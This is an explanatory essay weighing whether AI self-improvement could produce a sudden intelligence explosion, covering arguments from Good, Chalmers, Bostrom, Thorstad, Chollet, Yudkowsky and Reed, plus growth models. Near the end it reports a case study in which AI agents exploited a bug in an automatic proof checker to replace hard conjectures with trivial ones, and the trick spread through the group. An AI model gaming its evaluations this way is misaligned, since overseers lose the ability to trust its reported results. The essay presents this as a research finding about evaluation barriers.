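# Is a sudden, self-driven intelligence explosion plausible if AI is specialised and intelligence depends on bodies and development?

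## What an intelligence explosion is, and why specialisation and bodies are said to prevent it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build better ones, each round faster than the last, until the machines are far more capable than people. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and it has since moved from speculation into company planning and policy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

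One of several kinds of objection that sceptics raise concerns the nature of intelligence. On this view, present AI is specialised, while general intelligence comes from having a body that acts in a world and from a long development, and nobody can hurry either.

### Good's argument

The original argument comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us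 how to control it.

The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good leaves implicit the step that turns this into an explosion, which is that the process repeats. The first AI creates a second, the second a third, and so on, each better at AI research than its maker. "Unquestionably" is a strong word for Good to use without giving figures for how much better each machine would be or how long each would take to build.

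The definition is also broader than the argument needs. It covers all intellectual activities, but the argument relies on only one of them, the design of machines. It would apply equally to a machine that was better than every engineer at designing machines but had no skill at diplomacy.

### Four claims under one name

The mildest claim is that AI helps AI research, and hardly anyone disputes it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the workshop's report, finds that the leading companies already use their own best models to help build the next ones. It describes one company employee who had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future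 models, far more than he could have made himself. Some observers see this as the start of Good's loop, while others think it is more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

A second claim is that the help compounds, because better AI gives better help in building the next AI. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people define the term very differently. Ord includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply a stricter test of whether the improver itself has improved. In the weak form, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. In the strong form, it gets better at improving itself, and they find no deployed system that has convincingly done so. In Self-Refine, for example, a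 language model (the kind of text-trained system behind chatbots) criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. One model revising its own output is a poor guide, though, to a company where many people and models work together on a successor. Compounding itself is not unusual. Better chips have long powered the tools that design better chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, but the share of the work done by machines might be new.

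Compounding help may still give steady growth, or growth that peters out. The third claim is that growth accelerates. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, take this to mean that each increment of capability arrives sooner than the one before. If automation made AI progress ten times faster and the pace then held steady, the change would be enormous but would not be acceleration in this sense. They would still call it an explosion, though the stricter usage, which reserves the word for growth that keeps speeding up, seems more useful. Whether growth accelerates depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which is a matter for growth models. The Georgetown workshop reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau.

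Ord observes that several recent models of an intelligence explosion track the efficiency of AI, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. An "efficiency explosion" would increase the number of AI workers without making any of them more intelligent. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since those workers could also do research on intelligence.

The fourth claim is that the acceleration is sudden, meaning that AI goes from roughly human-level AI research to far beyond it within about a year. Davidson and colleagues explain that this requires a loop with both short delays and large gains per round. They estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. Four such rounds fit into a year, so either each round must bring a very large gain or the time per round, which Ord calls the generation time, must get shorter. One way to shorten it is to rely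 on adjustments made after the main training run, which take much less time.

A person can accept the first of these claims, or the first three, and reject the last. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) similarly distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. The objection from specialisation and bodies is mainly that the change would not be sudden.

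### Three loops, and where the physical work is

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI can contribute to further AI progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. All of this happens inside computers, and an improved system can start on the next improvement almost at once.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC to make each chip better. Most of this work is thinking, but new processes must be tested in physical experiments, and factories then have to adopt them and produce a new stock of chips, which takes many months. The chip production loop increases the number of chips. All of its work is physical, since robots would mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the factories, and a new factory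 takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to arrive in that order, partly because robotics has progressed slowly. If the software loop is strong enough by itself, it produces a software intelligence explosion, the kind that could be most sudden. If it is too weak, the other two loops could still produce an explosion later and more slowly. A need for bodies would therefore affect some loops much more than others. Chip production requires machines that act in the physical world, whatever one believes about the nature of intelligence, but the software loop appears not to, so anyone who wants to rule out a sudden explosion has to explain why it would.

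### Specialised, general, embodied, developmental

A specialised system is competent at a limited range of tasks, and little of that competence transfers to other tasks. For example, a car's satellite navigation can plan a route across an unfamiliar city better than most drivers, but it cannot help them pack the boot.

"General" has at least two meanings, breadth of skill and efficiency in learning something new. Someone starting work in a café shows breadth by counting change, carrying a tray and calming an angry customer, and shows efficient learning by mastering an unfamiliar coffee machine by lunchtime. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the wide repertoire of an average educated adult from humanity's capacity to train for almost any task. It objects that both notions define generality by the human case and then treat humans as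 the model of it. It argues that people are themselves specialists, shaped by evolution to survive in the physical world. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) instead proposes that an "archipelago" of many specialised experts would already be a general intelligence. If that is right, the difference between specialised and general intelligence may be largely a matter of how many such experts a system contains.

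Embodied intelligence depends on a body that senses and acts. For example, people learn to balance on a bicycle by riding it, not by reading a manual. Grounding is a related but weaker notion. It means connecting words or internal representations to perception and action, as when a child connects the word "hot" with a burnt finger. A body is an obvious way to get grounding, but perhaps not the only one.

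Developmental intelligence builds up in stages, each depending on the earlier ones. A child first counts on its fingers, then adds in its head, and years later does algebra.

### Turing's child machine

The developmental idea is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people working for fifty years might write a program able to pass for an adult in conversation, and he wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from an initial state, an education and other experience, so he proposed programming a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of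 natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a remedy.

Turing was not very concerned about the machine's body. It would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he thought the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education needs only two-way communication between teacher and pupil. Keller could still move around and touch the things whose names she learned, however, so her case is weaker evidence about a mind with no body at all than Turing's remark suggests. At the end of the paper, he proposed starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or with a machine that had the best sense organs money could buy, which a teacher would instruct in English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and wanted people to try both.

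Good took up the same idea and described how it would lead to an explosion. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sets out a route from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to a baby, and then to a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. The machine in his 1965 paper also has senses and outputs, and is taught much as a child is. Good evidently saw no conflict between a machine's upbringing and the explosion that would follow it.

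### The sceptical argument

Set out in premises, the modern objection runs like this:

1. Current AI is specialised.
2. General intelligence needs a body and a development.
3. An intelligence explosion needs general intelligence.
4. So there will be no sudden intelligence explosion.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three lines, which imply only that an explosion must wait for a system with a body and an upbringing. To rule out a sudden one, the sceptic must add that the upbringing is slow and that each new generation of machines has to repeat it. Human children have to start afresh, but engineers can copy a trained model as many times as they have chips to run it, though a successor with a new design might need new training. Turing remarked that the parts of the machines of his day worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He drew no conclusion about childhood from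 this, but at that ratio a twenty-year childhood would take about a week if it consisted only of thinking. Physical events, such as a cup falling off a table, take as long for a robot as for a toddler, so the time a machine could save depends on how much of its development has to happen in the real world.

Tests of generality bear on premise 1, but their results are hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cautions that excellent performance on one type of task does not establish breadth, and that failure on an obvious task does not by itself disprove outstanding general intelligence. Some people reject the premise. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that present systems already qualify, because we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The premise is also about current AI, so even if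 it holds today, it may need to be defended again next year.

Premise 2 needs evidence from animals, children and machines. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, mainly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. This is weak support, because every agreed example is also made of living cells, and that alone does not show that intelligence needs cells. Experiments that varied only the body or only the experience would be much stronger evidence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives a more specific reason for doubt. It draws on a theory that sensing and moving help people form concepts in the first place. A language model, by contrast, has access to the physical world only through descriptions that humans supply. The paper leaves open whether such a system lacks something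 essential or is merely a different kind of intelligence. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, widen the requirement to other people, arguing that human intelligence is social and collective as well as embodied.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), however, argues that a system could pursue and achieve goals in a purely digital environment without physical intuition. It also concedes that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated world is so hard to build. This concession helps the sceptic, because a need for slow physical experience would delay an explosion even if the need were only practical.

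Even if the first two premises are true, the argument can fail at premise 3, which defenders and critics have often taken for granted. The AI researcher François Chollet set out to rebut a version in which the process starts from a "seed AI" with general problem-solving abilities slightly above the human level, as quoted in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. But Good's inference required only skill at designing machines. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. A specialist in AI research, without a body or a childhood, might then be enough to drive the software loop.

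The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which AI systems attempt AI research, and from the records of laboratories that use them. Toner and colleagues divide this research roughly into engineering, such as writing code and fixing bugs, and scientific work, such as choosing hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which ideas should get scarce computing power. At the time of their workshop, AI appeared to provide most of its value in engineering. If the scientific work draws on broad judgement that specialists lack, it will slow down the rest of the research, and premise 3 will regain much of its force.

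Even if premise 3 is false, a sceptic can argue that such a loop might produce ever better AI researchers and little else. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics long before it does so generally, and that in fields like biology it may have to learn from slower and costlier real-world feedback. The dispute then turns on whether AI systems specialised in AI research could work out how to build a general system without that feedback. If premise 2 holds for every possible machine, they could not, and the explosion would be limited to digital work until machines with bodies caught up.

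## Philosophical arguments for and against an explosion

Good did not work out the steps that lead from a machine that designs better machines to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers did. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

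1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

### Whether gains in intelligence compound

In support of the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. People can make human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at having children would not make the children more intelligent. Computer programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved, so a machine that reached the human level through them would probably soon pass it.

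The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Chalmers supposes that a machine exceeds its makers by some ratio and that every machine can design a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. After enough generations, these gains compound to reach AI++. This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a system gains in intelligence, its ability to design other intelligent systems grows in proportion. He admits that the thesis might fail, for instance because of diminishing returns. If every generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5 and the next 2.5, and the gains keep halving, the total gain will stay below 22 per cent however long the process continues.

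Chalmers is also cautious about timing. He uses "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. His argument could therefore be sound without the explosion being sudden. For a sudden explosion, he needs the further assumption that the machines run on ever faster hardware. He quotes an early calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later of MIRI, in which computers double in speed after every two years of research. Once the computers do the research themselves, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next six months. If physics allowed it, the whole infinite series would take four years.

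Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the other well-known philosophical argument. Bostrom takes the growth rate of a machine's intelligence to be "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the design effort put into the machine, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this weighted effort one more unit of intelligence requires. Once the machine does most of its own design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows by a fixed percentage a year, which may be small. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling the machine's intelligence halves the effort needed for the next unit. On this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

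David Thorstad, also a philosopher, thinks neither argument is well enough supported. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, called their growth assumptions implausible, while the published version, Thorstad (2024), calls them "undersupported". The milder word fits his case better, because much of it shows how little evidence there is for them. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single comparison. Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The comparison also confuses intelligence with talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed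 a computer.

Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance falls is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If roughly constant effort produced those doublings, each unit of progress must have become easier as the machines improved. But the effort was far from constant. Thorstad cites economists who estimate that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on research.

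He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Researchers find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit gains. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leaves the last tenth unchanged, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Energy, money and the size of atoms set further limits. Rapid growth can also look permanent shortly before it flattens out. For example, a model from 1960 projected that the human population would become infinite in 2026.

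Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. So if his argument against an explosion is right, even a general machine with a body and a period of development would not set one off.

Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, however, the survey measured performance in Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in points is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had already recognised that an argument for an explosion that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on a logarithmic version of that scale. Settling the question requires explaining which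 scale matters and why, which neither side has really done.

Falling productivity is also less of an obstacle if a company can add researchers quickly. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss the same eighteenfold figure and estimate that a company could run about twenty times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Chip makers needed four decades for a comparable increase. But the copies would still have to wait for their experiments, and an explosion would need such increases repeatedly as ideas kept getting harder to find.

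Copies may also be less useful than new colleagues. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the idea of an explosion against Thorstad and other critics. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies would bring no new ideas or training, but they could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less able people. He expected copying and hiring to work about equally well. A critic replied that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science progresses through disagreement.

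Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from the strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but treats a short burst of self-improvement, large enough to matter for safety, as credible. This concedes much to Thorstad, who was arguing against growth that continues until machines exceed people as people exceed mice. His objections have much less force against a burst that takes AI ten or a hundred times further and then fades. He says himself that falling productivity may not greatly threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge.

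### Whether intelligence belongs to its situation

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet disputes the notion of intelligence that Thorstad was willing to grant. He argues that intelligence is always skill at particular problems, in a particular body, environment and culture. Improving the brain alone can therefore raise intelligence only so far, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not by itself raise a factory's output. Chollet concludes that there will be no explosion, because it would require a brain that improves without limit while everything around it stays the same. Yudkowsky responds to the essay almost line by line in a reply that MIRI published.

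Chollet's most abstract argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but objects to the average, because most of the possible worlds it includes have no regularities. In such a world, an observer who sees a coin land heads a thousand times in a row learns nothing about the next throw, and learning is useless. The actual world is full of regularities, and some learners can pick up more of them than others.

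He illustrates this with three ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. The first always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal if that is the coin's bias and poor otherwise. The second is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next throw a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads after M heads and N tails. With 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. The rule starts at 50 per cent and adjusts equally well to a bias of 73 per cent or 7 per cent, though some of its early predictions are poor. The third is a human being, who is more general still. If the throws run heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each throw with near certainty, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every throw.

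So generality comes in degrees, and the theorem does not imply that humans have the most. It does show that every learner needs some assumptions that suit its world. People get theirs from evolution and upbringing. A machine must also get its assumptions from somewhere, so a sceptic can argue that it will need something similar.

Chollet argues that human intelligence is specialised for the human body. He suggests that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body on the sea floor might not survive more than a few days, because it comes prepared for hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. Yudkowsky answers that this may be true of the parts of the brain that control movement, but that people can learn to fly aeroplanes with the rest of it. Given a console and an octopus-like robot, they could learn to operate it or train software to do so. Even if an AI needed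 three days to master such a body, there is no obvious reason why that would matter. The premise that a mind needs some experience doesn't imply that it needs a lot, or that getting it takes decades.

The logic seems right, but "three days" is only a supposition. Yudkowsky takes the figure from AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go after three days of playing against itself. A computer can play Go as fast as its hardware allows, but it can't speed up an arm moving through water unless somebody has a simulation good enough to replace the water.

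Chollet also cites feral children, who grow up without human culture and, he writes, never acquire human language or intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that all our ancestors grew up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them, just as there was none for a visual system that develops properly in the dark. Feral children show what human brains depend on, but other kinds of intelligence may not depend on the same things. This reply undermines the claim that intelligence requires a human upbringing, but it does not identify a cheaper substitute for a childhood, which an AI company would need.

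Chollet also argues that if the brain were what limits us, people with the highest IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and gain extraordinary power. Most of them do not, so he concludes that the environment is the limit. This argument is weak because human brains differ so little from one another. Yudkowsky points out that the same reasoning would imply that humans could never reach the Moon, since even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

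### One mind and a whole civilisation

Chollet's better argument is that designing a superhuman AI would take a whole civilisation. No human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. If people eventually build superhuman AI, it will be the work of billions of brains over thousands of years, helped by books, mathematics and computers. An AI would be one more contributor to this civilisation and, like any of us, could not build its own superior alone.

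In reply, Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that one agent cannot get much further than a whole civilisation. People had studied chess and Go for centuries, but single programs overtook them. He adds that human minds combine badly because speech is a slow way to exchange ideas. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

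Chess and Go are unusual, however, in having fixed rules and an undisputed winner, which designing a better mind lacks. Even so, Chollet's premise doesn't clearly support his conclusion. The company in the example from Genewein and colleagues would run a large population of artificial researchers, rather than a solitary genius, and give them a shared library and shared tools, which is the kind of arrangement Chollet credits with human progress. If civilisation makes minds powerful, an artificial civilisation might do the same.

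His last argument is that civilisation already improves its own problem-solving, yet science has advanced at a roughly linear rate despite growing effort. Physics did not achieve more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He argues that any system that improves itself meets bottlenecks and resistance from its surroundings. Military empires, for example, can use each conquest to make the next, but they do not grow for ever.

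Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially, and that "linear" is an odd description of the last ten thousand years. This answers Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot sustain exponential growth. It gives less support to an explosion in the strict sense, which requires the percentage growth rate to rise rather than stay constant. Yudkowsky largely agrees with Chollet about recent science and blames bureaucracy, but offers little evidence. Chollet does not explain how he compares one half-century of physics with another, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure relativity and quarks on the same scale.

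Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether brains limit AI research. Chollet denies that brains were ever a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but could do no new physical experiments. He guesses that progress would speed up about fiftyfold, with the rest of the gain lost to waiting for computers. If he is right, the researchers would still do fifty years of work in one, so bottlenecks alone do not settle whether an explosion would be sudden.

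### The supply of real problems

Tom Reed has revived the objection in a form that drops Chollet's concern with bodies and keeps his concern with the world outside the machine. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. He denies that superintelligence across all domains would quickly follow:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practising them.
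2. Practice requires real problems, and a reliable verdict on each attempt.
3. For most tasks, only the outside world supplies these, and it does so in its own time.
4. So an AI that improves itself inside a data centre will not get good at most tasks.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. An isolated AI would raise its scores on tests of skill without becoming more skilled.

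Reed's main evidence is that the internet contains a great deal of writing about most kinds of work but few records of people doing it. Training on this, he writes, is like trying to learn chess from the commentary without seeing the games. No archive records every step in negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself, and this may be why AI has improved so quickly at it.

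Reed considers three ways round the shortage. First, an AI might learn from far fewer examples, but he answers that even a very efficient learner learns nothing without any. Second, it might practise in a simulation. Reed thinks this fails wherever success depends on what other people want, because their preferences do not exist in any usable form until they react to an actual offer. He gives the example of the board game Twilight Imperium, where his weeks of planning fail within minutes of meeting opponents. Third, automated researchers might invent a method for learning on the job, so that the AI could learn everything else after leaving the data centre. Reed objects that they would need a varied set of real problems to find out which method worked.

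Domains in which a computer can check the answers are a good test of these arguments. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced by AI, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. They also mention AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices. Checking a proof doesn't require waiting for customers or voters to react. In such domains a data centre can both supply the problems and check the answers, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. This is compatible with Reed's argument, which already exempts programming.

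But mechanical checks can mislead even in the domain where Reed expects machines to do best. He cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems repair real software. The software's human maintainers would have rejected almost half the repairs that automatic graders accepted, which supports his worry about scores.

Only some progress in AI research is easy to measure. A researcher can measure how much computing power a new training method saves, but not whether the resulting model would manage a company well. If measurable progress is enough to keep the software loop going, Reed's argument does not rule out a sudden explosion in AI research and programming, though it does rule out assuming that medicine, diplomacy and business would advance with them.

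Two of Reed's premises also look too strong. People evolved a capacity to learn without facing problems in calculus, yet they learned calculus. Reed might reply that this capacity evolved in response to the whole physical world, but the example still suggests that learning ability can extend well beyond the problems that produced it. Many problems also arise at once, and a company with a hundred million users gets a vast amount of feedback in a day. Waiting is unavoidable only where each piece of feedback is slow to arrive, as in finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years. Reed wants AI companies to deploy their systems widely before anything dramatic happens, and they already do, though not for every kind of work.

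He makes one observation about current practice that deserves some weight. He quotes a supplier of practice environments as saying that one engineer spends about a week building each environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. If general ability were easy to produce, companies would have little reason to pay for this. But the employee in the Georgetown workshop's report generated about a thousand such environments with internal AI tools, which suggests that each one may not take a week for much longer.

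### An explosion without a general agent

All of these objections are aimed at a machine that is, or soon will be, good at everything. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes accelerating AI progress that doesn't require one. Drexler treats AI research as a collection of limited tasks, such as proposing a design, writing the code or testing the result, which specialised systems could take over one after another. Once these systems did enough of the tasks, better systems would speed up the development of still better ones, even if no single system understood the whole process or tried to improve itself. The research process as a whole would improve itself, as already happens in an industry that uses machine tools to make better machine tools.

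Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by logical argument. Because many people doubt that "intelligence" names one measurable thing, he restated his argument without the word. Let G be any ability that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at making systems with more of it. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, G will explode unless something intervenes. Let H be some other ability that people care about. H will explode too if large enough increases in G always bring increases in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

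Thorstad's objection to Turing, that design talent and intelligence are different things, helps this version, because if he is right a machine may need only the design talent. The link from design talent (G) to other abilities (H) is more doubtful. Chalmers thinks it is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and says each case needs its own argument. He also allows G to lead to H indirectly, by bringing the ability to create systems that have H. A machine that specialised in programming and knew nothing about surgery might still design one that could learn surgery, though Reed would answer that the new machine still needs patients to learn on.

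Drexler's proposal assumes that the tasks can be cleanly separated, which may not be true of the scientific side of AI research. Current practice only partly supports it. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in the AI collectives of 2026 is often superficial. Developers give copies of one general model different roles, and much of the gain comes from many copies working in parallel. Today's systems therefore suggest that companies have found it easier to start from one broad model, but they do not show that true specialists could do the job.

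### Three routes to self-improvement, and the problem of checking it

Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. They consider four paths, including self-improvement, which they divide into three mechanisms by analogy with human history.

The genetic route changes the AI's design (its code, training methods or chips). Human genes change slowly, so genetic change has contributed little to human ability in recent millennia. This route may matter much more for AI, because an AI system can read and edit its own code.

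In the memetic route, AI builds on earlier work, as human culture does. Every proof, tool or worked solution that an AI produces can save effort later, and developers can train the next model on the best of them. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in this way while its basic design stayed the same. Machines can therefore accumulate knowledge somewhat as Chollet says civilisation does, though so far this has worked best where the rules are fixed.

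In the cooperative route, AI systems divide up the work, and the resources they save go into more systems and finer specialisation. According to the paper, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. The paper leaves open whether this will matter for machines, given how shallow their specialisation is at present.

They think weak forms of these loops are probably already running, but do not claim to know whether the loops will accelerate or fizzle out. Two of the obstacles they discuss correspond closely to the objections above. One, which they call the abstraction barrier, is that current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones from raw experience. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton, would arrive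 at general relativity. If AI must discover new concepts in nature, it will have to test them there, and more computing power does not make a chemical reaction run faster.

The example is only an intuition, and the comparison is hardly fair, because no single person educated before Newton would have arrived at general relativity either. It took many people and more than two centuries of observation. The paper allows that a large collective of AI systems might exceed human organisations even if no member could cross the barrier. It applies the resulting delay particularly to improving hardware, and it is less obvious that the delay would affect the software loop.

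The evaluation problem directly affects software, and they regard it as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Repeated self-improvement requires a way to tell whether each new system is better than the last. Fixed tests soon become too easy. Once the systems are better than people at the work, people can no longer judge the results, or can't judge them fast enough. A system under strong pressure to raise its score will also search for flaws in the scoring.

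Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference, with an automatic proof checker marking the results. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no means of stopping the cheats. Mathematics with a mechanical checker was expected to be the domain least exposed to Goodhart's law, so this result is a problem for anyone hoping to run the software loop without supervision. However, engineers can fix this sort of bug once they know about it.

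The paper suggests two possible remedies. Developers could have AI systems generate new tests, for example by setting problems for one another, though nobody yet knows how to make a practical set of such tests measure general ability. Or they could judge the systems by open-ended achievements such as scientific discoveries, which are harder to fake. But discoveries are rare, so a self-improvement loop that relied on them for feedback would have to wait for each one.

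## Growth models: when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

The falling research productivity that Thorstad describes slows self-improvement, while a company's ability to copy artificial researchers speeds it up. Growth models express each effect as a number so that we can compare them.

### The standard model

Several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. Economists call the theory behind it semi-endogenous growth. In the notation that Ord uses, the equation is:

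Rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for crowding, since people doing research at the same time duplicate some of one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers get about 1.7 times as much done. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about 29 per cent when β is 0.5 and by half when β is 1.

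So with a constant number of researchers, percentage growth would keep slowing. Jones suggested that technology has nevertheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. Another economist, Michael Kremer, looked at the past million years and found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, as more people came up with more ideas, which made it possible to feed a larger population.

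The loop is shorter for AI. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, or AI labour per chip, and suppose that AI can do all the research itself. Labour is then the stock of chips, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

Rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

In the software loop C stays fixed, so whether growth speeds up depends on the exponent of A. Better software adds λ to the exponent by enlarging the workforce, and subtracts β because it leaves fewer easy improvements to find. If the exponent is 1, A grows by a constant percentage. If it is greater than 1, the percentage keeps rising, which is an explosion in the strict sense. That happens when λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1).

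This ratio, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both definitions have a threshold of 1, but the values differ. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 1.5, while Ord's r is 1.25.

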